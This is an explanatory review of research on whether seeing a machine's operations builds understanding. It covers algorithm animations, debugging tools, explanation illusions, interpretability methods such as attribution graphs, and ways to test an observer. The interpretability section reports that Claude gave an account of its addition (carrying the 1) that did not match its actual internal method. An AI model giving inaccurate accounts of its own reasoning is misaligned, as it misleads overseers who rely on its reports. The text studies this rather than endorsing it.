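So an activity seems to help more when people can't complete it without working on the rule behind the steps. A person can choose colours for a Shellsort animation without knowing why the method sorts. It is much harder to keep predicting the next step correctly without some grasp of the rule. Even prediction depends on knowing the basics. In the binomial heap experiment, students who often mispredicted also did badly on the final test, although they had seen the right answer each time. Some drew structures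 that weren't binomial heaps.

### Asking a program why

Programmers looking for a fault already have a question, but with an ordinary trace they have to search for the answer. *Designing the Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2004) describes a tool that lets them ask that question directly. Suppose someone is writing a version of Pac-Man, and the character fails to shrink when a ghost touches it. The programmer chooses a question like "why didn't Pac-Man resize?" from a menu. The Whyline then works backwards through its record of the run and draws a timeline of the relevant events, such as a condition that was false and the earlier action that made it false.

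A plain trace records only what happened, so observers can't answer a "why didn't" question from it alone. The Whyline lets them answer such questions by using the program's code as well as the record of the run to find the instruction that never ran and what prevented the program from reaching it.

In a small study, Ko and Myers compared people debugging the same faults with and without the Whyline. The tool cut debugging time by a factor of nearly eight, and people who had it completed 40% more of their tasks. The researchers later built a version for Java, described in *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (2009). Programmers who used this version succeeded about three times as often as those with ordinary tools, and about twice as fast.

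These gains are much larger than those in the animation experiments, but asking questions may not explain all of them. The Whyline also analyses the run and removes everything irrelevant to the question. A programmer who received the same short timeline without asking for it might do almost as well, but neither study tested this. Both studies also measured how well people repair a fault, which someone can do without learning how the rest of the program works. Designers have since applied a similar idea to language models, building interactive views that let readers inspect individual steps of a reasoning trace.

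*Live programming* displays show the values of variables beside the code and update them as the programmer types. In one design, each line of a loop has a small table next to it with a row for every pass. According to *CrossCode* (2023), such displays make it easy to find a variable's value at a particular line but are less helpful for understanding how a sorting method gradually puts a list in order. To understand that, the viewer still has to step through the code and piece the answer together.

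Live values are more promising for checking code that someone else wrote, because the question is often whether the values are right. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, built an editor that combined an AI assistant with live values and tested it with 17 people. Some had the live display, while the others had to run the suggested code themselves to see what it did. The live display made people less likely to trust wrong code or to distrust correct code. For some tasks, it also made checking less mentally demanding.

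Seventeen people is a small sample. The display also shows values only for the inputs that someone tries, so its user still has the important job of choosing them. For instance, it would reveal the bug in Bloch's binary search only to someone who thought to try an enormous list.

### What people learn just by watching

Several of these experiments also provide some evidence in favor of passive displays. In the depth-first search study, students who only watched averaged 5.27 on the harder questions, compared with 4.50 for students who had extra time with the text. The gap is about half a standard deviation, but with 22 people in each group it could be due to chance. The Georgia Tech students who finally understood Shellsort did so while watching someone else's animation, but they had already struggled to build their own.

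Research on other subjects also finds some benefit. *Instructional Animation Versus Static Pictures* (Höffler and Leutner, 2007) combined 76 comparisons and found an average advantage for animation of 0.37 standard deviations. *Does Animation Enhance Learning?* (Berney and Bétrancourt, 2016) combined 140 and found an advantage of 0.23. With an advantage of 0.23, a randomly chosen person who saw the animation would outscore a randomly chosen person who saw still pictures about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if animation had no benefit. Most of the 140 comparisons found no significant difference.

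Berney and Bétrancourt found animation's advantage over still pictures mainly where learners could not control the pace, which doesn't fit well with the view that learners need that control. This is possibly because people who control a set of still pictures can study each step for as long as they like, so movement adds less. But most of this research concerns things like pumps, brakes and biological processes, which have a visible form. Byrne and colleagues warn against applying such results directly to algorithms, where the animator has to invent what the viewer sees.

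A commentary can explain why each step happens, which movement alone does not show. In experiments by Richard Mayer and colleagues, students who watched an animation of a bicycle pump while hearing an explanation were better at solving new problems than students who did not see the animation. Presenting the words and pictures at the same time helped. For algorithms, it may not matter much whether people hear the words or read them. Zavgorodniaia, Tilanterä and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *Algorithm Visualization and the Elusive Modality Effect*, using an animation of a method for finding the shortest route, and found no advantage for speech.

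The R5 display may have worked for passive viewers for a similar reason, since its labels told them what each action was for. The label "Detect Human" gives the purpose of the flashing lights, whereas viewers who see a bracket move have to infer why it moved. R5's observers also had an easier test, because they had to say what one robot was doing, while the students had to carry out an algorithm on new data. *Qualitative Evaluation of Visualizations for List Based Iteration* describes students who often called a set of program visualizations clear and helpful, but who showed a flawed understanding of how a program works through a list when they were given a new problem in the same format.

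## The case that the display produces only a feeling of understanding

Students who call a visualization clear and then struggle with a new problem may not have noticed any gap in their knowledge. Critics of run-time displays think this happens often and does harm because confident people check less.

### Rating, explaining and rating again

The best-known evidence comes from experiments in 2002, in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people judge their own knowledge of how things like zippers and can openers work. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants rated their understanding of 48 items. For four of these, they then wrote an explanation that showed how each step led to the next. They also answered a question that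 required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

People rated their understanding of a mechanism lower after trying to explain it than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people think they understand a mechanism more deeply than they do. General overconfidence doesn't fully account for it, because people overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again for devices, in three studies with 607 participants in total.

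Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, summarise the causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed for people overestimating their understanding. People who can name the main parts of a device tend to assume they know how those parts work. They also overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. It is harder to tell whether an explanation is complete than whether one has recalled a fact, such as the name of a capital city. Most people also rarely practise explaining complicated things.

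Rozenblit and Keil expected the illusion to be stronger for devices with visible parts. Someone looking at a bicycle can work out much of the mechanism on the spot, and may mistake what they work out for knowledge they already have. But when people add the missing chain to a drawing of a bicycle, many loop it around both wheels, which would make the bicycle impossible to steer.

If this is right, a run-time display could strengthen the illusion, because it makes parts visible and often names them. A person who sees "Detect Human" light up on the R5 robot's screen has a name for what the robot is doing, and may feel that they know how it detects people. But Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated their knowledge of everyday objects, not of a machine they had just watched working. Chromik and colleagues studied whether the illusion also affects people who receive explanations of an AI model.

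### An AI model that predicts loan defaults

The participants played private lenders on an imaginary website. A table showed 16 loan requests, each with an AI model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The model, a *random forest* of 100 decision trees that vote on the answer, used seven facts about each applicant.

The table also explained each estimate by shading facts red if they raised the risk and blue if they lowered it, with a stronger colour for a larger effect. The shading came from *Shapley values*, which assign each fact a share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. The average risk was 32%, and for one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points. Participants could load more requests or invent an applicant and see what the model predicted.

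Forty people did the study on a video call with a researcher, and 107 did it alone online. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage.

| When participants rated their understanding | On a video call | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
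| After a test on predicting the model's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On the eight-question test, people on the video call averaged 2.85 correct answers and people online averaged 2.66. Guessing would have produced 1.86, so participants had learned enough to answer only about one more question correctly. By the end, the online group rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations.

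This is good evidence that people overrated their understanding, but weaker evidence that the explanations caused this. The online group already rated their understanding at 4.33 before the shading appeared, and the shading raised that by only 0.42. Nobody took the test before seeing the shading, so it may have improved their knowledge as much as their confidence. The shading also wasn't a run-time display, since it came from a separate calculation and participants never saw the trees vote.

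According to *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, merely knowing that an explanation is available can give people a false sense of understanding, which leads them to rely on an algorithm's recommendations without good reason.

### A website that appears to work hard

People can also like a display for reasons unrelated to understanding. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) asked people to search for flights on a simulated travel website. Some waited for their results while a progress bar filled. Others waited just as long but also saw a changing list of the sites the program was "searching" and the fares it had "found". Everyone received the same flights.

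In the first experiment, with 266 participants, people who saw the list rated the service's value at 5.36 out of 7, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar. In the second, 118 people tried two websites that gave the same results, one instantly and the other after a wait. When the slower site showed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute, compared with 42% and 23% when it showed only a progress bar.

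Buell and Norton propose that people who see a service working think it has made an effort for them, feel grateful, and value it more. Some people who watched R5's display similarly concluded that the robot was thinking. Information about the amount of work had less effect than watching it. In another experiment, some people saw a list of about 100 sites before a 30-second wait with only a progress bar. They later estimated that the program had searched 53 sites. People who watched the running list estimated only 28, but valued the service more.

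In a fourth experiment, the website supposedly searched either 3 or 36 sites, and it displayed that number to everyone with the results. On average, people who had watched the search estimated that it covered about 12 sites, while those who had not watched estimated about 9. The difference was similar whether the displayed number was 3 or 36. So for the three-site search, watching apparently moved people's estimates further from the number they had been given.

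The customers were judging a service, and visible effort is often a reasonable sign of quality. But when the results were bad, the display lowered ratings. On an imitation dating website, people who waited 15 seconds for an unattractive match rated the service 2.47 if they had watched it search and 3.23 if they had seen only a progress bar.

But these experiments show why designers can't use people's approval of a display to measure what they have learned from it. People liked watching the display even though there was no real search to learn about. Someone who has missed an important step also can't rate the display lower for it, because they don't know they missed it. The same caution applies to the students who liked algorithm animations and the phone users who said they would trust R5 in their homes.

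### A visible formula for apartment prices

The strongest evidence that showing a model's workings can do harm comes from four experiments with 3,800 participants. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. One version of the model started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Another also used six other facts, such as the distance to the subway.

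In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Two groups saw the model's formula, which used two facts about each apartment for one group and eight for the other. Two more groups used the same models without seeing the formulas, and the last group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment, so the groups with a model differed only in how it was presented.

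After practising on ten apartments, people with a model estimated what it would predict for each of twelve more. They then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People without a model gave the apartment a lower price.

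People who saw the two-fact formula predicted the model's outputs much better than the other groups that had a model. The published statistics imply an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations, so the test measured a real gain in understanding. But people who saw the eight-fact formula did worst of all, so showing a formula did not help when it contained too many facts.

People who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the strange apartment. The researchers repeated the experiment with prices typical of the whole country, then changed the procedure to find out why this happened. The effect sizes in this table are approximate conversions from the published statistics.

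| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did people who saw the formula correct the model less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original version | Yes, by about 0.2 standard deviations |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the United States | Yes, by about 0.3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No reliable difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People did not have to predict the model's output | Yes, by about 0.35 |
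| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual mix of rooms | No reliable difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers in the formula took up people's attention, so people didn't notice that the apartment was odd. The warning drew their attention back to the apartment, which would explain why the harm disappeared.

They also considered whether predicting the model's price had influenced people's own estimates. People who understood the formula could correctly predict a high price, which may have affected their own estimate. People who couldn't see the formula wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the unusual layout, so they expected a lower price, and this mistake may have helped them judge the apartment. This can't be the whole explanation, because the harm remained in the fourth experiment, when people no longer had to predict what the model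 would do.

The same display therefore improved one kind of understanding and impaired another. People who saw the short formula knew more about how the model worked in general and were better at predicting it, but they were less able to catch the mistake. Researchers who tested only one of these abilities would have judged the display a success or a failure depending on which they chose.

The evidence that false confidence caused the harm is weak. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula rated their confidence in the model's predictions only a quarter of a point higher, out of five, than people who had the eight-fact model without its formula. This difference did not reliably reappear in the second experiment, although the harm did. On ordinary apartments, where people would have done better to copy the model, the two groups followed it equally closely. Distraction fits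 these results better than an illusion of understanding does. The harm was also modest, and it appeared in judgements about only one or two invented apartments.

### Seeing without knowing

Ananny and Crawford argue more broadly in *Seeing without knowing* that transparency often fails to deliver accountability, even when the display is accurate and the viewer is paying attention. Accountability here means that people can find out what a system is doing and make someone answer for it.

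A display may produce only a feeling of understanding because people learn about a complicated system by interacting with it as well as by looking inside, which fits the experiments on algorithm animation. An organisation can also release so much information that nobody finds the important part. Finally, a system may change after someone has inspected it, so an accurate view of it today may mislead people next month.

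Much of what people need to know is also outside the machine. The apartment formula came from sales in one part of Manhattan between 2013 and 2015. The formula doesn't show this, so a person could follow every step of the calculation and still use it in the wrong city. For this reason, Ananny and Crawford recommend looking at the whole system, including the people and institutions that build and use it, though someone who understands all of that may still have no power to change it.

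This argument is about what displays can't provide, and it rests on reasoning and examples rather than experiments. It gives no reason to think that someone who wants to know why R5 has stopped would be better off without the screen. A defender of displays can accept nearly all of it and still say that seeing the mechanism is a useful start.

### When people have to explain, and when the feeling is right

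Defenders can also point out that the illusion shrinks when people have to explain what they think they know, which a display could ask its viewers to do. In the loan study, people on the video call lowered their average rating from 4.60 to 3.95 after writing down how the model worked. The online group barely changed theirs, perhaps because they made less effort. They spent about seven minutes writing, compared with eleven on the call, and lowered their ratings substantially only after they saw their test results. Asking people to explain may therefore do little unless they make a serious attempt or find out whether they were right.

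A lower rating also isn't necessarily more accurate. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing lowers people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things. Some of the drop may therefore be general modesty, and a person could become more modest about a machine without learning which part they had misunderstood.

The other reply is that people who feel they understand are sometimes right. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that understanding and the sense of understanding are often disconnected, but this doesn't rule out both rising together. Both were higher among the science centre visitors who had R5's display. In the video study, only accuracy clearly rose, which is nearly the opposite of what the critics predict.

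The claim that displays produce *only* a feeling of understanding goes well beyond this evidence. Rozenblit and Keil did not test displays, Buell and Norton did not test understanding, and Chromik and colleagues did not test what people knew before they saw the explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did compare people with and without a short formula, and those who had the formula learned something from it. The evidence still supports a more modest criticism, that people's confidence is a poor guide to how much a display has taught them.

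Understanding can be incomplete without being an illusion. Heck (2026) makes this point in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* about scientists, whose explanations always leave something out. Heck advises treating explanations as provisional and using methods that can expose their faults, such as registering hypotheses before collecting data. Someone watching a machine can do much the same by writing down what they expect it to do next and then checking.

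The apartment researchers used their own formula in this way. They saw that the model put a high value on each bathroom, worked out which apartments it would get badly wrong, and tested participants on those apartments.

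## The case that raw operations must be analysed before anyone can understand them

The apartment formula was readable because its terms were bathrooms and square feet. Most steps inside a modern AI system have no such names. A neural network, the kind of program behind a language model, passes long lists of numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) call these lists "opaque to a human reader" in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

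On this view, a complete record of the numbers a machine computes is only data. Someone still has to find out which parts of the machine belong together, propose what each part does, and test the proposal by changing the part. Slower playback and better highlighting can't replace that work.

In the *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Leibniz similarly imagined a machine that could think and perceive, and that a person could enter like a mill. The visitor would find only "pieces which push one against another", and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception can't be mechanical, but that doesn't follow, because a visitor to a real mill who had never heard of flour would also see only moving pieces.

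### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

It is hard to tell whether an analysis has explained a brain, because nobody knows the correct explanation. So in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I. An Atari games console used a nearly identical version.

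Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or tiny switches, connect. They used that wiring diagram to build a simulator that calculates the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data for each second simulated. Jonas and Kording ran ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the recordings cover them starting up.

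They also said in advance what a satisfying answer would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. To add two numbers, it sends them from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains an adder made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Electrical engineering students learn this hierarchy, and a good analysis should recover at least some of it.

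In one method, the researchers damaged the chip by forcing each transistor permanently on, then checked whether each game could still draw its first frame. About 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, and about as many were necessary for none. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. The transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, which one game happened to need in its first moments and another didn't. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a transistor needed only by Donkey Kong is specialised for that game.

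The other analyses also found real patterns:

| Analysis | What it found | How that compares with the real chip |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several apparent types, some matching real roles such as storing a value | The chip has one physical type of transistor |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with a strong preference for certain brightness levels | None of the five published examples directly controls brightness |
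| Looking for coordination among 64 transistors | Very weak links between pairs but strong coordination overall, as in brains | Very simple interactions produced the pattern |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms resembling brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | Some correct links, such as from the registers to the accumulator, which holds results | In Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers |
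| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that track the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip computes |

None of this came close to the textbook account. More data would not have helped, because the researchers already had all of it. Intervening is not enough either. Disabling a transistor does test cause and effect, but it answers a poor question when the transistor is the wrong unit to study and "Donkey Kong" is the wrong task.

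Jonas and Kording say that better questions might have taught them much more. The damage experiments would have been far more informative if they had controlled the program to make the chip repeat one addition. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* goes further and argues that someone who tested the chip module by module, then used the wiring diagram to combine the results, might reach a description that would satisfy an engineer. The difficulty is knowing what the modules are, since nobody has a settled list for the brain as engineers do for a chip they designed.

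The chip was also an odd place to look for an explanation of the games. Their rules are in the program on the cartridge, so someone who understood the processor perfectly still couldn't say why Donkey Kong throws barrels. The study is good evidence that people can have complete access to a machine, apply routine statistics, and still not understand it, but it isn't evidence that such a machine is hard to analyse for someone who picks the right parts.

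### Tracing an answer through a language model

Picking the right parts is the first step in an *interpretability method*, a technique for analysing a model's internal computation and describing what its parts do. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed by the AI company Anthropic. The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the internal steps that led a model to a particular word.

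The researchers start by replacing the neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. They train a second network whose units, called *features*, have to do the neurons' work. Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

The first term is the squared difference between the neurons' output and the output of the features that replace them. The second term grows as more features become active, and λ sets its weight. A larger λ leaves fewer features active, which makes the result easier to read but less accurate. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the team used 30 million features, of which only about a hundred are active at any one word or word fragment. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

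Next they trace how the features affect each other on one prompt. The contribution of an earlier feature *s* to a later feature *t* is

contribution = *a* × *w*

where *a* is how active *s* is and *w* is the strength of the connection from *s* to *t*. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a strength of 0.5. It contributes 2, and the sum of all such contributions determines whether "say Austin" becomes active. This arithmetic is only possible because the researchers hold some of the model fixed, including *attention*, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another. They also add "error nodes" to the graph for whatever the features failed to reproduce.

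The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. An automatic step removes the least influential parts, typically leaving a tenth of the nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

So far the graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change a group of features in that model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered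 "Sacramento".

R5's display didn't need this test because its labels came from the plan that controlled the robot, whereas a label that a researcher attaches to a feature may be wrong.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

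The graph shows a different method, in which no feature carries a 1. Two main routes run side by side. One estimates the size of the answer: features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to one for a sum near 92. The other deals only with the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair, as if the model had memorised that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

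Ameisen and colleagues tested this account by suppressing features. When they suppressed the ones for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98. The estimate of size was intact, and the last digit was the one 9 + 9 would give. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers rightly mention this as a warning against reading too much into the exact numbers. There is better evidence that the two routes are separate, because suppressing the features for approximate size did not affect the last-digit route.

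A recording of 36 + 59 alone could not have revealed what the features do. A feature that responds whenever one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 would look the same as a feature for the number 95. The researchers therefore ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. On such a plot, the feature that responds to final digits makes a regular grid.

The lookup feature also appeared in texts that contain no sums. In one, the model had to supply the year for a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so the answer was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998. Someone who had only watched the model write the citation would have had no reason to suspect that it was adding.

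Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model described a method it didn't use because it learned to add and to explain addition separately. In their account, training pushed it towards any method that produced correct sums, while its explanations imitate those people write. However, the model wrote its account of carrying the 1 after giving the answer, so the example doesn't settle how far to trust reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

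### A quarter of the prompts

The published examples are successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained researcher can often spot a key mechanism within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture after one or two hours, before any follow-up tests. The team found the raw graphs "not particularly useful" on their own and had to build an interactive viewer, so the results of this analysis need a display too.

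Some failures come from what the method leaves out. The model was asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, and it picked (B), 1945. The graph showed that a feature marking the correct option had favoured "B", but not how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened in attention, which the graph left out. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later added attention to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). In another case, the model refused a request for password-stealing software that was disguised with scrambled spelling. The researchers couldn't trace why, because nearly everything in the graph above the scrambled words was an error node.

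A more basic worry is that the features may reach the same answer by a different path from the neurons. In a small test model, the version built from features chose the same next word as the original on only 50% of moderately difficult prompts. Error nodes make the outputs match on any single prompt, but they don't guarantee that both versions compute the output in the same way. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both versions in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged in the layers after that, which is why the experiments on the original model matter so much.

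This analysis now takes much less labour. Anthropic released its tools for models with public weights in May 2025, and in 2026 two projects automated the labelling. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model describe each feature and group the descriptions, at a cost of 3 to 61 cents a graph. They tested this method on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, using a small Google model, and it found a group for the unstated middle step, such as Texas, in 97 of them. On arithmetic, though, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure. When the team ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and had another model choose the ten most promising graphs, people judged two of them interesting.

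In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group units by what drives them and what they affect, then score each group's label by how well a language model can use it to predict those patterns. On the Dallas type of question, human and machine labels worked about equally well for predicting what drives a group, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. Machine labels worked better for predicting a group's effect on the output, with an average correlation of 0.81 against 0.65 for human labels.

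Even so, two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which they could make measurable progress. Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on safety work that should prove useful within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words.

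Other researchers now doubt that the neurons needed replacing. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons are predictable and that each needs only a short description. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the famous examples of tangled neurons, partly because their tools were weak. If this is right, the objection to the microprocessor study applies here too, and the methods produced some of the apparent mess. Analysis would then be easier, but a list of neuron activity would still be numbers until somebody had described and tested the neurons.

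### Patterns that fool the analyst

An analysis can also produce a convincing picture that reveals nothing about the program. A *saliency map* colours the parts of an image that supposedly had the most influence on how a program classified it. On a photograph of a bird, the map might trace the bird's outline, which looks like proof that the program relied on the bird.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested saliency maps by replacing a network's learned values with random ones, a layer at a time. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map of its reasoning ought to change. Some maps did change, but those from a method called guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even with the network's higher layers randomised. The method was mostly picking out edges in the photograph, which don't depend on what the network has learned.

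Labels for neurons and features have a similar weakness, because they depend on which texts the researcher looks at. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in a language model. A neuron's top sentences often had an obvious theme within one collection of texts, but could have a different, equally obvious theme in another. A researcher who checked only one collection would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

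A label can also describe when a unit is active but miss what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that pushes a model towards the word "John", both for the writer of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool named John the Ripper. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. When Shone and Dunlap looked at each neuron's effect on the output instead, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

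These errors resemble the case of the transistors that seemed tuned to a certain brightness. In each case, somebody found a real regularity and gave it a name that went beyond the evidence. The remedy in each is to change the part, or the data, and see whether the name still fits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues follow this advice with a method that translates a model's internal numbers directly into sentences. Its training doesn't explicitly reward faithful sentences, so they checked their main findings with other techniques.

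### Can people predict the model any better?

A correct analysis may still not help its readers. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this carefully in an early study, *Evaluating Explainable AI*. People first predicted what a model would do with new cases, then studied explanations of its behaviour, then predicted again. In a second kind of test, they saw a case with the model's answer and predicted how altering the case would change the answer. The models judged whether film reviews were favourable and whether a person's income was high.

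Few of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped. LIME, which estimates how much each fact or word pushed the answer one way or another, improved predictions about income. Another, which compared a case with typical examples, helped with the altered cases. People's ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones had helped them.

Larger experiments with image classifiers also gave mixed results. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested saliency maps on 1,150 people. The maps helped people predict the behaviour of a program that told wolves from huskies by looking at the background, but didn't help them predict a program's mistakes on a harder set of photographs. This is reasonable because saliency maps show where a program looks, and two similar animals may differ in details at the same spot.

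*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can predict how a single internal unit will respond. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a unit, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They scored 92% when the pictures were ordinary photographs and 82% when a computer had generated them to excite the unit as much as possible, compared with 50% for guessing. Both kinds of analysis helped, but generating pictures, the more sophisticated method, helped less than showing a few well-chosen photographs.

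Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used a similar task on nine networks. None of the modern ones was easier for people to predict than a network from 2014. Cammarata reports the opposite trend, with nearly every neuron in the last layer of an improved network now easy to interpret. These findings may differ because of the tools as much as the networks, since Zimmermann's participants had only sample images to work from.

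In research on language models, another language model now often takes the place of the human reader. To check their labels, Patel and colleagues gave a model ten passages and asked it to pick the five that activate a given group of features. Guessing would score 50%. The model scored about 82% with labels for groups made by people and between 82% and 84% with labels for groups made automatically. This is a useful check that a label carries information, but it doesn't show whether a person who studied the graph for 36 + 59 would be better at predicting the model's next mistake in arithmetic. Even a person who got better at this might miss other errors, as people did with the apartment formula.

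The table compares internal analysis with the other ways of showing how a machine reached its output. "After-the-fact explanations" are accounts that a person or program produces after the output, such as Claude's story about carrying the 1.

| | What it exposes | How to check that it is faithful | Who can use it | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time displays | Goals, steps or values in one run | Compare the display with the code, or confirm that it takes its data from the part in control | Anyone, if the labels are readable | Describing a robot, carrying out an algorithm, finding faults in programs |
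| Reasoning traces | Text that a model writes before its answer | Change the question or the text and see whether the answer changes to match | Anyone who can read it, if the developer shows it | Judging whether answers are right, with and without the text |
| After-the-fact explanations | An estimate of which inputs mattered, or an account in words | Scramble the model and see whether the explanation changes, or compare it with a traced computation | Anyone, though many people misread them | Predicting a model's outputs, with mixed results |
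| Internal analysis | Features or neurons, and the links between them that led to an output | Change a part of the original model and see whether the output changes as predicted | Trained researchers with access to the model's internals | Predicting single units in image models; for attribution graphs, mostly language models as readers |

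## How to test whether an observer has understood

People who hold the four positions disagree partly because they measure different things. The robot researchers scored people's descriptions, the animation researchers gave people problems on new data, and critics of displays compared people's confidence with their test results. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, suggest treating understanding as a set of abilities. A person can have some of these abilities and lack others, so no single test is enough.

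### Seven measures

The questions in this table concern the binary search program and its list of eight numbers.

| Measure | Example | What a good result shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | How well do you understand how the program finds a number? | The person feels they understand | Whether they do |
| Free description, scored against the real mechanism | Describe how the program finds a number. | They can state the rule | Whether they can use it, or are repeating words from the screen |
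| Predicting the next output | What will the program return for 42? | They can anticipate ordinary behaviour | Whether they know the method, since a left-to-right search would also return 6 |
| Predicting the output after a change of input | Someone swaps 21 and 27. What will the program return for 21? | They know what the output depends on | Whether they could predict the effect of other changes |
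| Finding a fault | A damaged copy reports that 27 is missing from the original list. Where does it go wrong? | They can tell correct steps from incorrect ones | Whether they understand the parts that work |
| Choosing an intervention that works | What would make the program find 21 in the swapped list? | They can act on what they know | Whether they know why the remedy works |
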